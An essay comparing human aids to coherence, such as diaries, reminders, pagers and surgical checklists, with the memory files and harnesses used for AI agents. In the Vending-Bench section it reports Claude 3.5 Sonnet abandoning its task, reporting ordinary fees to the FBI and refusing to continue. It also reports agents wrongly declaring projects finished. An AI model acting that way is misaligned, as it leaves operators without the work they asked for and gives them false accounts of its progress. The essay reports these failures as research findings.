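# Notes, plans and commitment devices as supports for human coherence, and whether AI scaffolding does the same job

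## What coherence means and how people and language models lose it

People rely partly on external aids to stick to long-term goals. They write notes, keep calendars, make plans, promise results by a deadline, and sometimes set up penalties for giving up. Engineers now equip AI agents with memory files, task lists and outside checks that look similar. It is an open question whether these tools do the same job for AI agents.

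By his own account, the Victorian novelist Anthony Trollope kept at projects of many months with the help of a calendar, a running list of page counts and a deadline. He had a career in the Post Office, and nothing obliged him to write novels on any particular day. For each new book he took a diary, divided it into weeks for the period he had allowed himself, and entered the number of pages he wrote each day. He usually set himself about 40 pages a week, of 250 words each, though the quota ranged from 20 to 112. If he idled for a day or two, the diary showed the gap and he had to make up the work. He finished *Doctor Thorne* in Egypt, where he was negotiating a postal treaty, and began *The Bertrams* the next day.

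Coherence means acting for the same ends across times and situations, without undoing one's own work. It is a property of a series of actions, so a single choice can't show whether someone is coherent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dynamic Choice* (2007) illustrates this with a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that passes electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1000. Once a week he may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so each step seems worth taking. If he takes them all, he ends up rich but in excruciating pain, an outcome he would have refused at the start.

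An agent can be intelligent without being coherent. The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) treated the two as separate scales in an informal survey. Some scientists ranked 60 organisms, people, institutions and AI models by intelligence, meaning capability regardless of how well the entity uses it. Others ranked the same 60 by coherence. The raters largely agreed about intelligence and disagreed widely about coherence. The wording may be part of the reason, since the instructions put the question about coherence in three ways:

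- how well the pursuit of a single fixed utility function (one unchanging score for every outcome) explains the entity's behaviour
- how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals
- how far the entity avoids undermining itself

A commenter on *Anthropic's Hot Mess paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that this account of coherence conflates at least two notions, which seems right. Acting for the same ends without undoing one's own work is a weaker requirement than maximising a fixed utility function, and a person with many goals can meet it. For example, a parent who puts work first one year and the children first the next has no fixed utility function, but she may never undo anything she has built.

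Coherence is also separate from having good goals. A fraudster who keeps two sets of accounts straight for ten years is highly coherent, and a kind person lacks coherence if they promise help to everyone and deliver it to no one.

### Four ways to lose a goal

The simplest lapse is forgetting. Someone means to post a letter on the way to work but does not remember until the evening, though their wish to post it never weakened.

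A person can also have too much to hold in mind at once. In *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, the philosophers Heath and Anderson give the example of multiplying 43 by 87 in one's head, which means working out 21, 280, 240 and 3,200 and then adding them. Each step is easy, but most people fail because they cannot remember all four products long enough to add them. A project with thirty open tasks can fail in the same way, even when the person in charge could do any one of them.

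People can also lose coherence when their immediate situation draws them away from a plan. Heath and Anderson describe someone who intends to go running every morning, but pouring the coffee and opening the newspaper start a different routine, and the run then feels like an interruption. The runner has neither forgotten the plan nor decided against it.

The last lapse is a reversal of preference as a temptation comes near. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who wants to save for retirement. She prefers saving when the chance to save is still some way off, but each time it arrives she prefers one more small indulgence and plans to start next time. She can do this for decades without changing her view of what she wants from life.

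Different lapses need different remedies. A note on the door helps the person with the letter but does very little for the saver, who already knows what she planned.

People sometimes abandon a goal for a good reason. A doctoral student who drops a thesis topic on finding that someone has already published the result has changed her mind, and carrying on would be a mistake. Heath and Anderson distinguish a lapse from a change of mind by whether the person could have expected to regret abandoning the goal. If she could, she has in some sense wanted the original thing all along.

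The test of regret is useful for showing that two preferences conflict, but it does not show which should prevail. Heath and Anderson cite a study by Jay Christensen-Szalanski of women who had decided before labour to do without pain relief. A majority changed their minds once active labour began, and almost all of these returned to their original view within three months of the birth. By the test of regret, asking for pain relief was the lapse. Heath and Anderson point out that one might just as easily side with the woman in labour, who by then knew what the pain was like, and suspect some self-deception in the preference she held before and after.

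### How a preference reverses

The saver's trouble is present bias: extra weight on what is immediate, which makes preferences reverse as a temptation comes near. Psychologists often model it with a hyperbolic formula,

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of a reward, D is the delay before it arrives, V is its value to the person now, and k sets how steeply value falls with delay. Take k = 1 per day, and a choice between 60 units on some date and 100 units one day later.

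Ten days before the smaller reward, the 60 is worth 60/11, or about 5.5, and the 100 is worth 100/12, or about 8.3, so the person prefers to wait for the 100. When the day comes, the 60 is worth 60/1 = 60 and the 100 is worth 100/2 = 50, so the person takes the 60. The two values cross half a day before the smaller reward arrives, when each is 40. The preference reverses even though the rewards are the same and the person has learned nothing new, because the extra day raises the divisor only from 11 to 12 ten days out but doubles it from 1 to 2 at the moment of choice.

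Under exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies value by the same fraction d, so a reward of A after D days is worth V = A × d^D. A reward of 100 that comes one day after a reward of 60 is worth (100/60) × d times as much, however far away both are, because the shared delay cancels out. The person always waits for the 100 if d is above 0.6 and always takes the 60 if d is below 0.6. Even an extremely impatient exponential discounter therefore never reverses their preference as the rewards get closer.

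| Days until the 60 arrives | Hyperbolic, k = 1: value of the 60 and the 100 | Exponential, d = 0.9: value of the 60 and the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.5 and 8.3 | 20.9 and 31.4 |
| 1 | 30 and 33.3 | 54 and 81 |
| 0.5 | 40 and 40 | 56.9 and 85.4 |
| 0 | 60 and 50 | 60 and 90 |

A k of 1 per day keeps the arithmetic short, but it is far steeper than people's usual discounting. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) puts the human figure for choices about money at about 0.013. At that rate nobody would take 60 today over 100 tomorrow. The reversal still happens, but it needs a longer gap between the two payments. When the 60 is available immediately, a person would prefer it only if the 100 came more than about 51 days later.

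The formula describes the pattern without explaining it, and Heath and Anderson use it only as a model. A constant daily risk that the reward will vanish before it arrives cannot explain the pattern. *An anticipated surprise-hazard framework for risky intertemporal choices* (2025) points out that such a risk produces exponential discounting and therefore no inconsistency. *Toward an Attentional Model of Time Discounting* (2025) lists other possible explanations, including a mixture of several discount rates and the effects of learning under uncertainty, and adds its own based on attention. Whichever explanation is correct, the person who prefers the 100 ten days ahead can foresee the switch, which is why the economists Robert Strotz and Thomas Schelling took an interest in people who bind themselves in advance.

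### Models, context windows and harnesses

A language model is a large network that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. Training sets the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and in ordinary use those weights stay fixed. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) accordingly defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. The model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words coded as integers, and produces its output one token at a time.

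The context window is the limited amount of text, including both input and output, that a model can take into account in a single call. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, has a window of one million tokens, enough for several novels.

A model by itself answers once and stops, so engineers make an agent by putting the model inside a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Suppose a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file.

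1. Codex assembles a prompt. It contains a list of available tools, the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user, the current working folder and the request itself.
2. The model returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that prints the README.
3. If the model has requested a tool, Codex runs the command, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again.
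4. The loop ends when the model returns a message with no tool request in it. A single task can take hundreds of rounds.

The software that does this work around the model is the harness, which some engineers call a scaffold. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists its usual parts: the loop, the catalogue of tools, a context manager that selects and shortens what goes back to the model, a memory that outlasts the session, and a verifier that checks whether the task was done instead of relying on the model's report. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reduces these parts to one purpose, giving the model at every step what it needs for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading. The model, its harness and the stored files together make up the system.

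A model starts each run with no memory of the last because running it does not change its weights. Even within a run, continuity depends on resending the history. Bolin notes that Codex keeps its requests stateless by including the conversation so far in each one, so the server does not have to keep the conversation between requests. Servers do store some computation for text they have just processed, which saves time and money but gives the model no extra information. When the history grows too long for the context window, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction, and continues from there.

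When a session ends, the model loses its history unless something saves it and returns it to the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic's engineers as writing that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". One of the company's remedies, described in Anthropic's *Memory tool*, is a folder of files that the model can read and edit across sessions.

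### The same lapses in AI agents

Models therefore normally forget between runs, while people forget only occasionally and by accident. Models also forget within a run, while the earlier text is still available. *FronTalk* (2026) tested models on building web pages over several rounds of feedback. Most of them had trouble with forgetting, including GPT-4o (2024) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), which otherwise handled long inputs fairly well. So an instruction may not affect what a model does, even when it is still in the context window.

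Language models can be overloaded too. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) measured 26 models answering questions about documents, and median accuracy fell by 10.4 percentage points when the input grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Length itself may not be the cause. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) held length constant and varied the content of the text. Adding a single statement that gave a rival value for the item in question multiplied the model's loss, a measure of its error, by between 9 and 110. If that holds generally, an outdated plan left in an agent's files is more harmful than a large volume of irrelevant logs. But the five models in that experiment were tiny by current standards, and both experiments tested looking up facts, which may be easier or harder than keeping to a goal over a long run.

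Language models can also be captured by the situation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks prematurely as it neared the limit of its context window. Engineers addressed this by having the harness reset the context. They now cite that fix as an example of relying on an assumption that stopped being true with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a cruder case. They offered models $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline between one and five years away, so that only the smaller sum could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, chose the larger sum about half the time. Its choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed the options, and hardly at all on the size of the reward. Leading models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 chose sensibly in 95 to 100 per cent of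 cases, as did the Claude models, though the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

There is little evidence that models reverse their preferences as people do. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked models to choose between $1,000 now and various sums 1 to 60 months later. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic discount curve, and larger models tended to fit such a curve better. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no orderly discounting in most of the models it tested. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured discount rates (k) below 0.005, several times lower than in people. They also found the preference unstable, since step-by-step reasoning made a four-billion-parameter model more present-biased and an eight-billion-parameter model more patient. In *EconEvals* (2025), Claude 4.5 Sonnet was both more patient and more consistent than the older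 Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

All of these results come from asking models about money they will never receive, after delays they will never experience. *Utility Engineering* and *EconEvals* both compared a payment now with a payment later. Neither tested whether the answer flipped as both payments moved closer to the present, which is what a reversal would require. Of the four lapses, present bias shows the weakest likeness between people and models, so a support that people need because of it may be less useful in an AI agent.

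Heath and Anderson note that only 15 to 20 per cent of adults call themselves chronic procrastinators or find that procrastination interferes with their major goals. That is fewer than they would expect from the research on discounting, and they suspect the reason is that human rationality relies heavily on outside support. Some engineers see AI agents similarly. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness, rather than as a model with some extras attached.

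Trollope might have written much less without his diary, and a model cannot resume the previous day's work without its harness. People are powerful even though they are incoherent when unaided. It is therefore unclear whether coherence is a property of a mind alone or of a mind together with its supports.

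## Writing things down: notes, calendars, reminders and checklists

Trollope's diary recorded his page counts, so he could work out how far behind he was. But it could affect his work only when he opened it.

Notes, calendars and alarms can help a person pursue a goal by storing information, letting the person work on that information, and bringing an intention back to mind when it is time to act. Few aids do all three well.

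### Paper as extra working memory

Multiplying 43 by 87, which defeats most people in their heads, takes eight easy steps on paper.

| Step | Done in the head | Written down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 3 | 21 |
| 2 | 7 × 40 | 280 |
| 3 | 80 × 3 | 240 |
| 4 | 80 × 40 | 3,200 |
| 5 | Units: 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Tens: 2 + 8 + 4 + 0 = 14 | 4, carry 1 |
| 7 | Hundreds: 2 + 2 + 2, plus the carried 1 | 7 |
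| 8 | Thousands: 3 | 3 |

The answer is 3,741. The person never has to hold more than a few single digits in mind and can forget each step once it is done.

Heath and Anderson point out that people write figures down in a form they can compute with, as well as to store them. The four products sit under one another in aligned columns, so nobody has to think about the 2 in 280 meaning two hundred. The same numbers scattered over the page would still be recorded but would be much harder to add. The abacus works similarly, with beads that stay where the user puts them and finger movements that replace mental arithmetic. Diagrams can help too. *Get the unbalance right* (2026) mentions studies in which people extracted information from a complex diagram more successfully when they could move its parts.

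A project with thirty open tasks benefits in the same way. Once the tasks are on a list, the person in charge can sort them by deadline, cross some out and notice that two of them need the same room on the same afternoon. She no longer has to hold all thirty in mind while she decides what to do next, though the list does not make her better at doing any of them.

### Records and reminders

A record has to be looked up, while a reminder, such as an alarm or a parcel propped against the front door, interrupts someone or gets in their way. Someone with too much to hold in mind needs a record, but someone who forgets to post a letter needs a reminder, because a note is useless if nothing prompts them to read it before the last collection. This kind of forgetting is very common. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022) cites diary studies in which 50 to 70 per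 cent of everyday memory failures were forgotten intentions rather than forgotten facts or names.

A reminder can also help the would-be runner who has drifted into drinking coffee and reading the newspaper. The runner still remembers the plan, so a training schedule on the fridge adds little, but an alarm at seven o'clock interrupts this routine while there is still time to run.

Neither is much help to the woman who keeps postponing her retirement saving. Hall, Johansson and de Léon (2013), in *Recomposing the Will*, count lists and schedules among the ways people spread their motivation into their surroundings, along with friends who push them and expensive tennis clubs. But they doubt that people can enforce contracts with themselves, and a list has the same weakness, since whoever wrote it can ignore it.

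### How much reminders help

Gilbert (2014), in *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, gave people ten numbered circles in a box on a screen. They had to drag the circles to the bottom in order, with exceptions to remember, such as dragging circle 3 to the top instead. They could keep the exceptions in their heads or use what psychologists call intention offloading, in this case by dragging circle 3 up beside the top edge at the start so that its position would remind them what to do when its turn came.

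People set more reminders when they had three exceptions to remember instead of one, and when arithmetic questions interrupted them. The interruptions did not make them less accurate, but they did in a second version, where the circles stayed locked until their turn so that nobody could set a reminder. The task lasts only seconds, but scores on it weakly predicted who would remember to visit a web page for a small payment over the following week.

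In a harder version, people forgot about 45 per cent of the exceptions when they relied on memory and about 5 per cent when they used reminders, as Gilbert and colleagues report. The effect outside the laboratory is also large. Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *Between Alarms and Scheduling*, asked 152 Portuguese students to send an email at 7 p.m. two days later, and counted those who did so within 15 minutes of the hour:

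- 37 per cent of those who had to rely on memory
- 84 per cent of those who set an alarm or a calendar reminder
- 92 per cent of those who scheduled the email on the spot for automatic delivery

The gap between alarms and scheduled emails could be chance, but the two help in different ways. A student whose alarm goes off still has to recall what it is for and write the email, while one who has already scheduled the email has nothing left to remember or do.

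### Whether people set too many

Reminders take time and effort to set, so it is possible to use too many. Gilbert's group measures this with a points game. A player can rely on memory and earn 10 points for each correct item, or use reminders and earn fewer points for each. The break-even price is

10 × (accuracy from memory) / (accuracy with reminders)

Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, found that players with no special training had an accuracy of about 65 per cent without reminders and 97 per cent with them. At those rates, they should have chosen reminders only when a reminded item was worth at least about 6.7 points. On average they switched to reminders at about 5.1 points, so they lost points by using reminders too often.

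People overused reminders partly because they underrated their own memory. Before the game they expected to get 47 per cent right from memory. Another group first did five practice rounds in which they predicted their score and then saw the real one, and their choices were off by an average of 0.8 points instead of 1.6. In a second experiment, making predictions without seeing the results did not help. Dislike of mental effort also matters, since paying people for their performance reduced the overuse without eliminating it in an experiment described by Gilbert and colleagues. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* (2025) found the same overuse in 600 people, though the average error was only about half a point.

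The game doesn't show that people set too many reminders in daily life. Using a reminder in the game means giving up several points out of ten, whereas setting a real one usually takes a few seconds, and missing a dose of medicine can be far worse than losing those seconds. People may also be overconfident about their memory, rather than underconfident, when the delay is longer. The students who had to remember the email unaided put their confidence at about 65 on a scale from 0 to 100, but only 37 per cent of them sent it on time. Older people seem especially likely to set too few reminders. In one of the studies that Gilbert and colleagues review, people aged 65 to 84 were overconfident about their memory, and they still did worse than younger people when everyone was free to set reminders.

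### Pagers and alerts after brain injury

The strongest tests of outside reminders come from people whose own memory or planning has failed. A notebook is often a poor remedy for them, because using one takes memory. *Memory rehabilitation*, a 2022 review, describes a 19-year-old with severe memory deficits who needed six months of intensive training to learn first what the sections of a notebook were for, then how to write in it, and then how to use it in everyday settings.

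NeuroPage avoids that problem. Staff enter a person's schedule into a computer, which sends messages to a pager at the right times, and the wearer only has to read them. A randomised trial tested it on 143 people aged 8 to 83, most of whom had had a head injury or a stroke. After two weeks of baseline measurement, one group received the pager for seven weeks and then gave it back, while the other group waited seven weeks before receiving it. More than 80 per cent of those who finished the trial did significantly better at everyday tasks, such as taking medicine and keeping appointments, with the pager than at baseline. That figure excludes people who dropped out, so it probably overstates the benefit somewhat.

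Most of those who improved were still doing better seven weeks after giving the pager back. *Compensatory strategies for acquired disorders of memory and planning* (2008) reports separately on 36 stroke patients, who returned to their original level, while people with head injuries as a group kept their gains. The stroke patients were older, more recently injured and worse at planning and self-monitoring. Among people with head injuries, those who were worse at planning also kept less of the benefit. A few weeks of prompts may be enough for some people to establish a routine they can then follow alone, while others may need the pager permanently.

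NeuroPage's messages name the task. Other researchers have tried alerts with no content, which only prompt people to stop and think about what they are supposed to be doing. In *Rehabilitation of executive function* (2002), brief tones interrupted ten people with brain injuries during a complex task. Patients often become absorbed in one part of this task and neglect the overall goal. *A randomized controlled trial of Assisted Intention Monitoring (AIM)*, by Gracey, Fish and colleagues, cites this and similar work as evidence that such cues can improve performance over 10 or 15 minutes.

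Their own trial tested the idea in daily life. They randomly assigned 74 people with brain injuries to two groups. The first group had two training sessions on managing goals and then received eight texts a day, at random times, reading "STOP", short for "stop, think, organise, plan". The control group spent the same amount of time learning about brain injury and playing Tetris, then received eight texts a day telling them to ignore the message. After three weeks, the control group switched to the training and "STOP" texts, and the first group's texts ended.

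When Gracey and colleagues combined both periods, people achieved 3.7 percentage points more of their daily intentions with the alerts, with a margin of error from 0.1 to 7.4. When they compared the original groups after the first three weeks, including dropouts, the difference was 1 point and could easily have been due to chance. The trial was too small for that comparison to settle much, but this is still weak evidence for a treatment that takes several hours of a therapist's time.

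NeuroPage and the "STOP" texts may have produced different results because they address different lapses. Gracey and colleagues excluded people whose memory was too poor to retain their intentions, so their participants mostly knew what they meant to do but failed to act on it. A text reading "STOP" can interrupt the wrong activity, but the person still has to recall the intended task and switch to it. The trials also differed in their participants and measures, so the gap between their results can't be attributed solely to putting the task in the message.

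### Checklists in the operating theatre

A checklist is a record, but an organisation can turn it into a reminder by requiring someone to read it aloud at a fixed moment. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through in three stages, before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the theatre. A competent team already knows it should do everything on the list, such as confirming the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counting the sponges and needles.

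*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared about 3,700 operations before a surgical checklist was introduced with nearly 4,000 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent and major complications from 11 to 7 per cent. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) made the same comparison across 101 hospitals and more than 200,000 operations. Deaths went from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and neither change was statistically significant. The Ontario figures are compatible with a fall of up to a fifth in the odds of death, but not with a fall close to the near-halving in the 2009 study.

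Ontario's hospitals had less room to improve, since their death rate was already lower than the other eight hospitals reached with the checklist. How people used the list probably mattered too. In the eight-hospital study, local teams introduced it with lectures and direct guidance, and data collectors recorded what staff did. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures rose from 34 to 57 per cent. Ontario required hospitals to publish their compliance rates, and they reported nearly perfect ones, but staff can tick every box without the surgeon stopping to listen. In an editorial published with the Ontario results, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation was that teams had not really used the list.

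A Dutch study by van Klei and colleagues (2012) fits Leape's view. At a hospital in Utrecht, patients whose teams completed the whole checklist had less than half the odds of dying of patients treated before it was introduced, while partial completion brought no detectable benefit. But teams are more likely to skip a checklist in a desperate emergency, so some of that difference must come from how sick the patients were. The eight-hospital study had no hospitals without the checklist for comparison, and staff may have been more careful while researchers were watching. The checklist itself probably didn't halve deaths.

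### What it costs to rely on notes

People tend to remember less of what they expect to look up. Silva and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who no longer had their photographs remembered the photographed objects less well than objects they had only looked at. In their own study, students who relied on memory reported thinking about the email nearly six times over the two days, compared with about three times for students with an alarm or a scheduled message. The students with aids therefore had less to fall back on if the aid failed. Four of the 51 scheduled emails did not go out on time. The aids made no difference to how much the students remembered of an unrelated news video.

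It is unclear whether this amounts to a lasting decline in memory. Ngai and Gilbert mention that heavy use of satellite navigation may erode people's sense of direction. Gilbert and colleagues think such fears are overstated because they rest on short-term evidence, and add that refusing a useful aid also does harm. Some tools even train the skill they replace. Heath and Anderson describe older Chinese merchants who, after years of using an abacus, can do long calculations without one, their fingers still moving slightly.

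Notes also go out of date. If a clinic moves an appointment from Tuesday to Monday and the patient does not change her calendar, she will go on the wrong day, and with more confidence than if she had relied on a vague memory. Keeping a list current takes work, and people who stop updating it soon lose trust in it.

People also learn to ignore alerts. In a 2006 review of drug-safety warnings in hospital prescribing software, van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of them. Many of the warnings were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often sensible, but the habit makes it easier to dismiss one that matters. The points game omits this effect, because a needless reminder loses the player a few points but doesn't make the next one less noticeable.

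### Whether literacy changes thinking in general

Some scholars have made the much larger claim that writing made new kinds of thinking possible. The anthropologist Jack Goody argued this in an essay with Ian Watt in 1963 and in *The Domestication of the Savage Mind* (1977). A reader can set two written statements side by side and notice that they conflict, whereas speech is gone once the speaker stops. Lists and tables take words out of conversation and prompt people to sort them. Walter Ong went further in *Orality and Literacy* (1982), arguing that writing restructures consciousness and that literate people think differently even when they are not reading or writing.

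Comparing literate people with illiterate ones is a hard way to test this, because most people learn to read at school, where they learn much else. The psychologists Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found an exception among the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script. People learned it from friends and relatives, outside school, and used it mainly for letters and personal records. Other Vai had learned to read Arabic by studying the Qur'an, or English at school, and many could not read.

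In *The Psychology of Literacy* (1981), Scribner and Cole reported that knowing the Vai script brought no general improvement in memory, logic or abstract classification. Schooling improved some of these abilities, and especially how well people explained their answers. Literacy had narrow effects that depended on how people used it. Those who wrote letters in Vai were better at explaining a board game to someone who had never seen it, a task that, like letter writing, requires a sense of what the other person doesn't know. Those who had memorised the Qur'an were better at recalling a list that grew by one word at a time.

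These results are strong evidence against Ong's claim about individual minds. They are weaker evidence against Goody's claim, much of which concerns what a society can do once it has archives, written laws and books that people can criticise generations later. The Vai used their script for few of these purposes, and tests on individuals could not have detected effects on a whole society.

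## Notes and memory files for AI agents

An AI agent may need many sessions to build a large program, and the model starts each one with no memory of earlier ones. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each arrives knowing nothing about the previous shift. The post describes how to use a few files to keep the work going across sessions.

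### Handing a project from one session to the next

Anthropic's engineers found that even Claude Opus 4.5 fell short when they ran it in a loop with compaction and gave it only a brief request, such as to build a copy of the company's chat website. It tended to attempt everything at once and run out of context halfway through a feature, without leaving notes on it. In the next session, the model had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the app to work again. Later in a project, it would start a new session, see that some features worked and declare the job finished.

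Their remedy gives the first session a different task from all the others. It prepares the project for them by writing three files:

- a setup script that gets the app running
- a progress file where each session logs what it has done
- a list of features, more than 200 for the chat website, with every one marked as failing

It also makes the first entry in Git, a program that stores successive versions of the code with a message explaining each change. One item on the feature list is that the "New Chat" button should create a fresh conversation. The item includes five steps for checking this and ends with a field called "passes", set to false.

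Each later session follows the same routine:

1. It reads the progress file and the Git history, then runs the setup script so that it starts with a working app.
2. It chooses one feature that still fails and builds it.
3. It tests the feature and changes the mark if the test succeeds.
4. It saves the code in Git and updates the progress file, leaving things tidy enough for another developer to start on something new.

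An agent that works on one feature at a time is less likely to run out of context with work half-finished. The list makes it harder for the agent to declare the project finished too early, because if 140 features are still marked as failing, there is clearly more to do. According to a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), the team stored the list in JSON, a rigid data format, because models were less likely to overwrite it.

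Anthropic later wrote in *Harness design for long-running application development* that this work had raised Claude's performance well above its baseline before reaching a ceiling. Outside engineers also liked it, including Artem Bredikhin, who credits the feature list, the compulsory tests and the habit of saving progress in small steps (quoted in InfoQ, 2026). These judgements come from people who build such systems, and they don't show which of the files helped most.

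### Compaction or a fresh start

When a session outgrows its context window, the harness can compact the history and let the same agent continue from the summary. Or it can clear the window and start a new agent with a handoff file, which records the state of the work and the next steps.

Compaction is simpler and keeps some continuity, but the agent can no longer see whatever the summary leaves out. It also didn't stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from wrapping up early, a habit engineers call "context anxiety". Anthropic explains that the habit can persist because compaction, unlike a reset, doesn't give the agent a clean slate.

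A reset loses everything that the handoff file omits. It also takes extra time and tokens, and someone has to build a system to pass work from one agent to the next.

The reasons behind earlier actions are easy to lose, and a software fault in 2026 showed how much they matter. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company's coding agent normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation. On 26 March, engineers made a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away, but the software deleted it again on every later turn. The model could still see its earlier actions but less and less of the reasoning behind them, and users complained that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The fault got past human and automated code reviews, and Anthropic fixed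 it on 10 April.

A harness can also save the text it removes from the context window. The engineering blog Irrational Exuberance describes an agent that receives its previous context window as a file after each compaction. The agent can then look up a detail that the summary left out, provided it detects that something is missing.

### Fetching notes and rewriting them

The simplest memory is a file that the harness adds to the prompt at the start of every session. This works less well for long-running agents, because notes pile up and a model's attention is limited. Anthropic advises using the smallest set of tokens that will do the job. Google's *Architecting efficient context-aware multi-agent framework for production* describes a framework that keeps the prompt small by separating what the system stores from what goes into the prompt, and having agents use tools to fetch anything more.

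One common way to fetch notes is a vector database. A small model turns each note into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When the agent searches, the database turns the query into a vector q, compares it with the vector n of each note, and returns the notes with the highest scores on

similarity = (q · n) / (|q| |n|)

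The score is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little in common. It measures whether a note is on the right subject, not whether it is true or current. An early system, Park and colleagues' *Generative Agents* (2023), ranked the memories of 25 simulated townspeople by recency and importance as well as similarity. Human judges found the characters less believable without memory, reflection and planning, but the system ran on GPT-3.5, so the result is now mostly of historical interest.

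Many agents also write and edit their own notes. The online guide *Anthropic Context Engineering* describes a version of Claude that played Pokémon for thousands of steps and kept tallies of its objectives, the regions it had explored and the tactics that worked in fights. These tallies let it continue after repeated resets. According to Anthropic, such an agent has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next.

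Some designers give part of the note-keeping to a separate process or agent. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for patterns and reorganises stored memories. In Xiaomi's coding agent, according to Ken Huang's newsletter *Agentic AI*, a separate agent fills in a form with fields for the current aim, the next action, the constraints and any errors. Only one agent may write to each file, so two agents can't corrupt it by editing at once.

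### Running a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether models can keep a simple business going over months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It looks for wholesalers online, orders stock by email, sets prices and directs a second agent that fills the machine and collects the cash. Another model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates sales from prices, the weather and the day of the week. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

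Each model received only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It could keep older information in a scratchpad, a vector database or a store that returned an entry when given its exact label. Each model had five runs, and one person with no prior knowledge of the task played once for five hours.

| | Average final net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
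| One person, one run | $844 | $844 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the person on average but had runs in which it sold nothing. Most collapses began on the morning of a delivery date given in a supplier's email, when the agent assumed the goods had already arrived, although they might not come until later that day. The second agent then reported that it had nothing to put in the machine. Instead of waiting or checking again, as a person would have, the models turned to irrelevant actions.

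In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported the charges to the FBI as a financial crime and refused to continue. o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages describing its tool calls in text instead of making them. A few runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash had given up, but hundreds of messages later it reread an old email, noticed the date and worked out that its goods had arrived after it first tried to stock the machine.

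Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between these collapses and a full context window. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the window filled and the average day sales stopped was only 0.17. It rises to about 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, though its window would not have filled until day 111. Even the higher correlation would be weak evidence that full windows cause the collapses, since a model that does less each day will take longer to reach both points.

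Other results from the same study are more convincing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its context window filled, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with a 10,000-token one. These results and the mistakes about deliveries suggest that the agents usually failed because of false assumptions rather than full context windows.

The memory tools did little to prevent this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries of its trading on its scratchpad but never retrieved them, though writing them may have helped it reason. The person used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers, which were worth looking up later.

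*Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, runs for a simulated year. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. Agents get better tools for taking notes and setting reminders than in the first version. In results from September 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515, and the top models used their tools at a steady rate all year with no sign of getting worse. Because the models and the tools both changed, these scores don't isolate the effect of better notes.

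Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, roughly four times GPT-6 Astra's average. The best agents now stay on the task for the whole year, so most of that gap probably comes from how well they buy and bargain.

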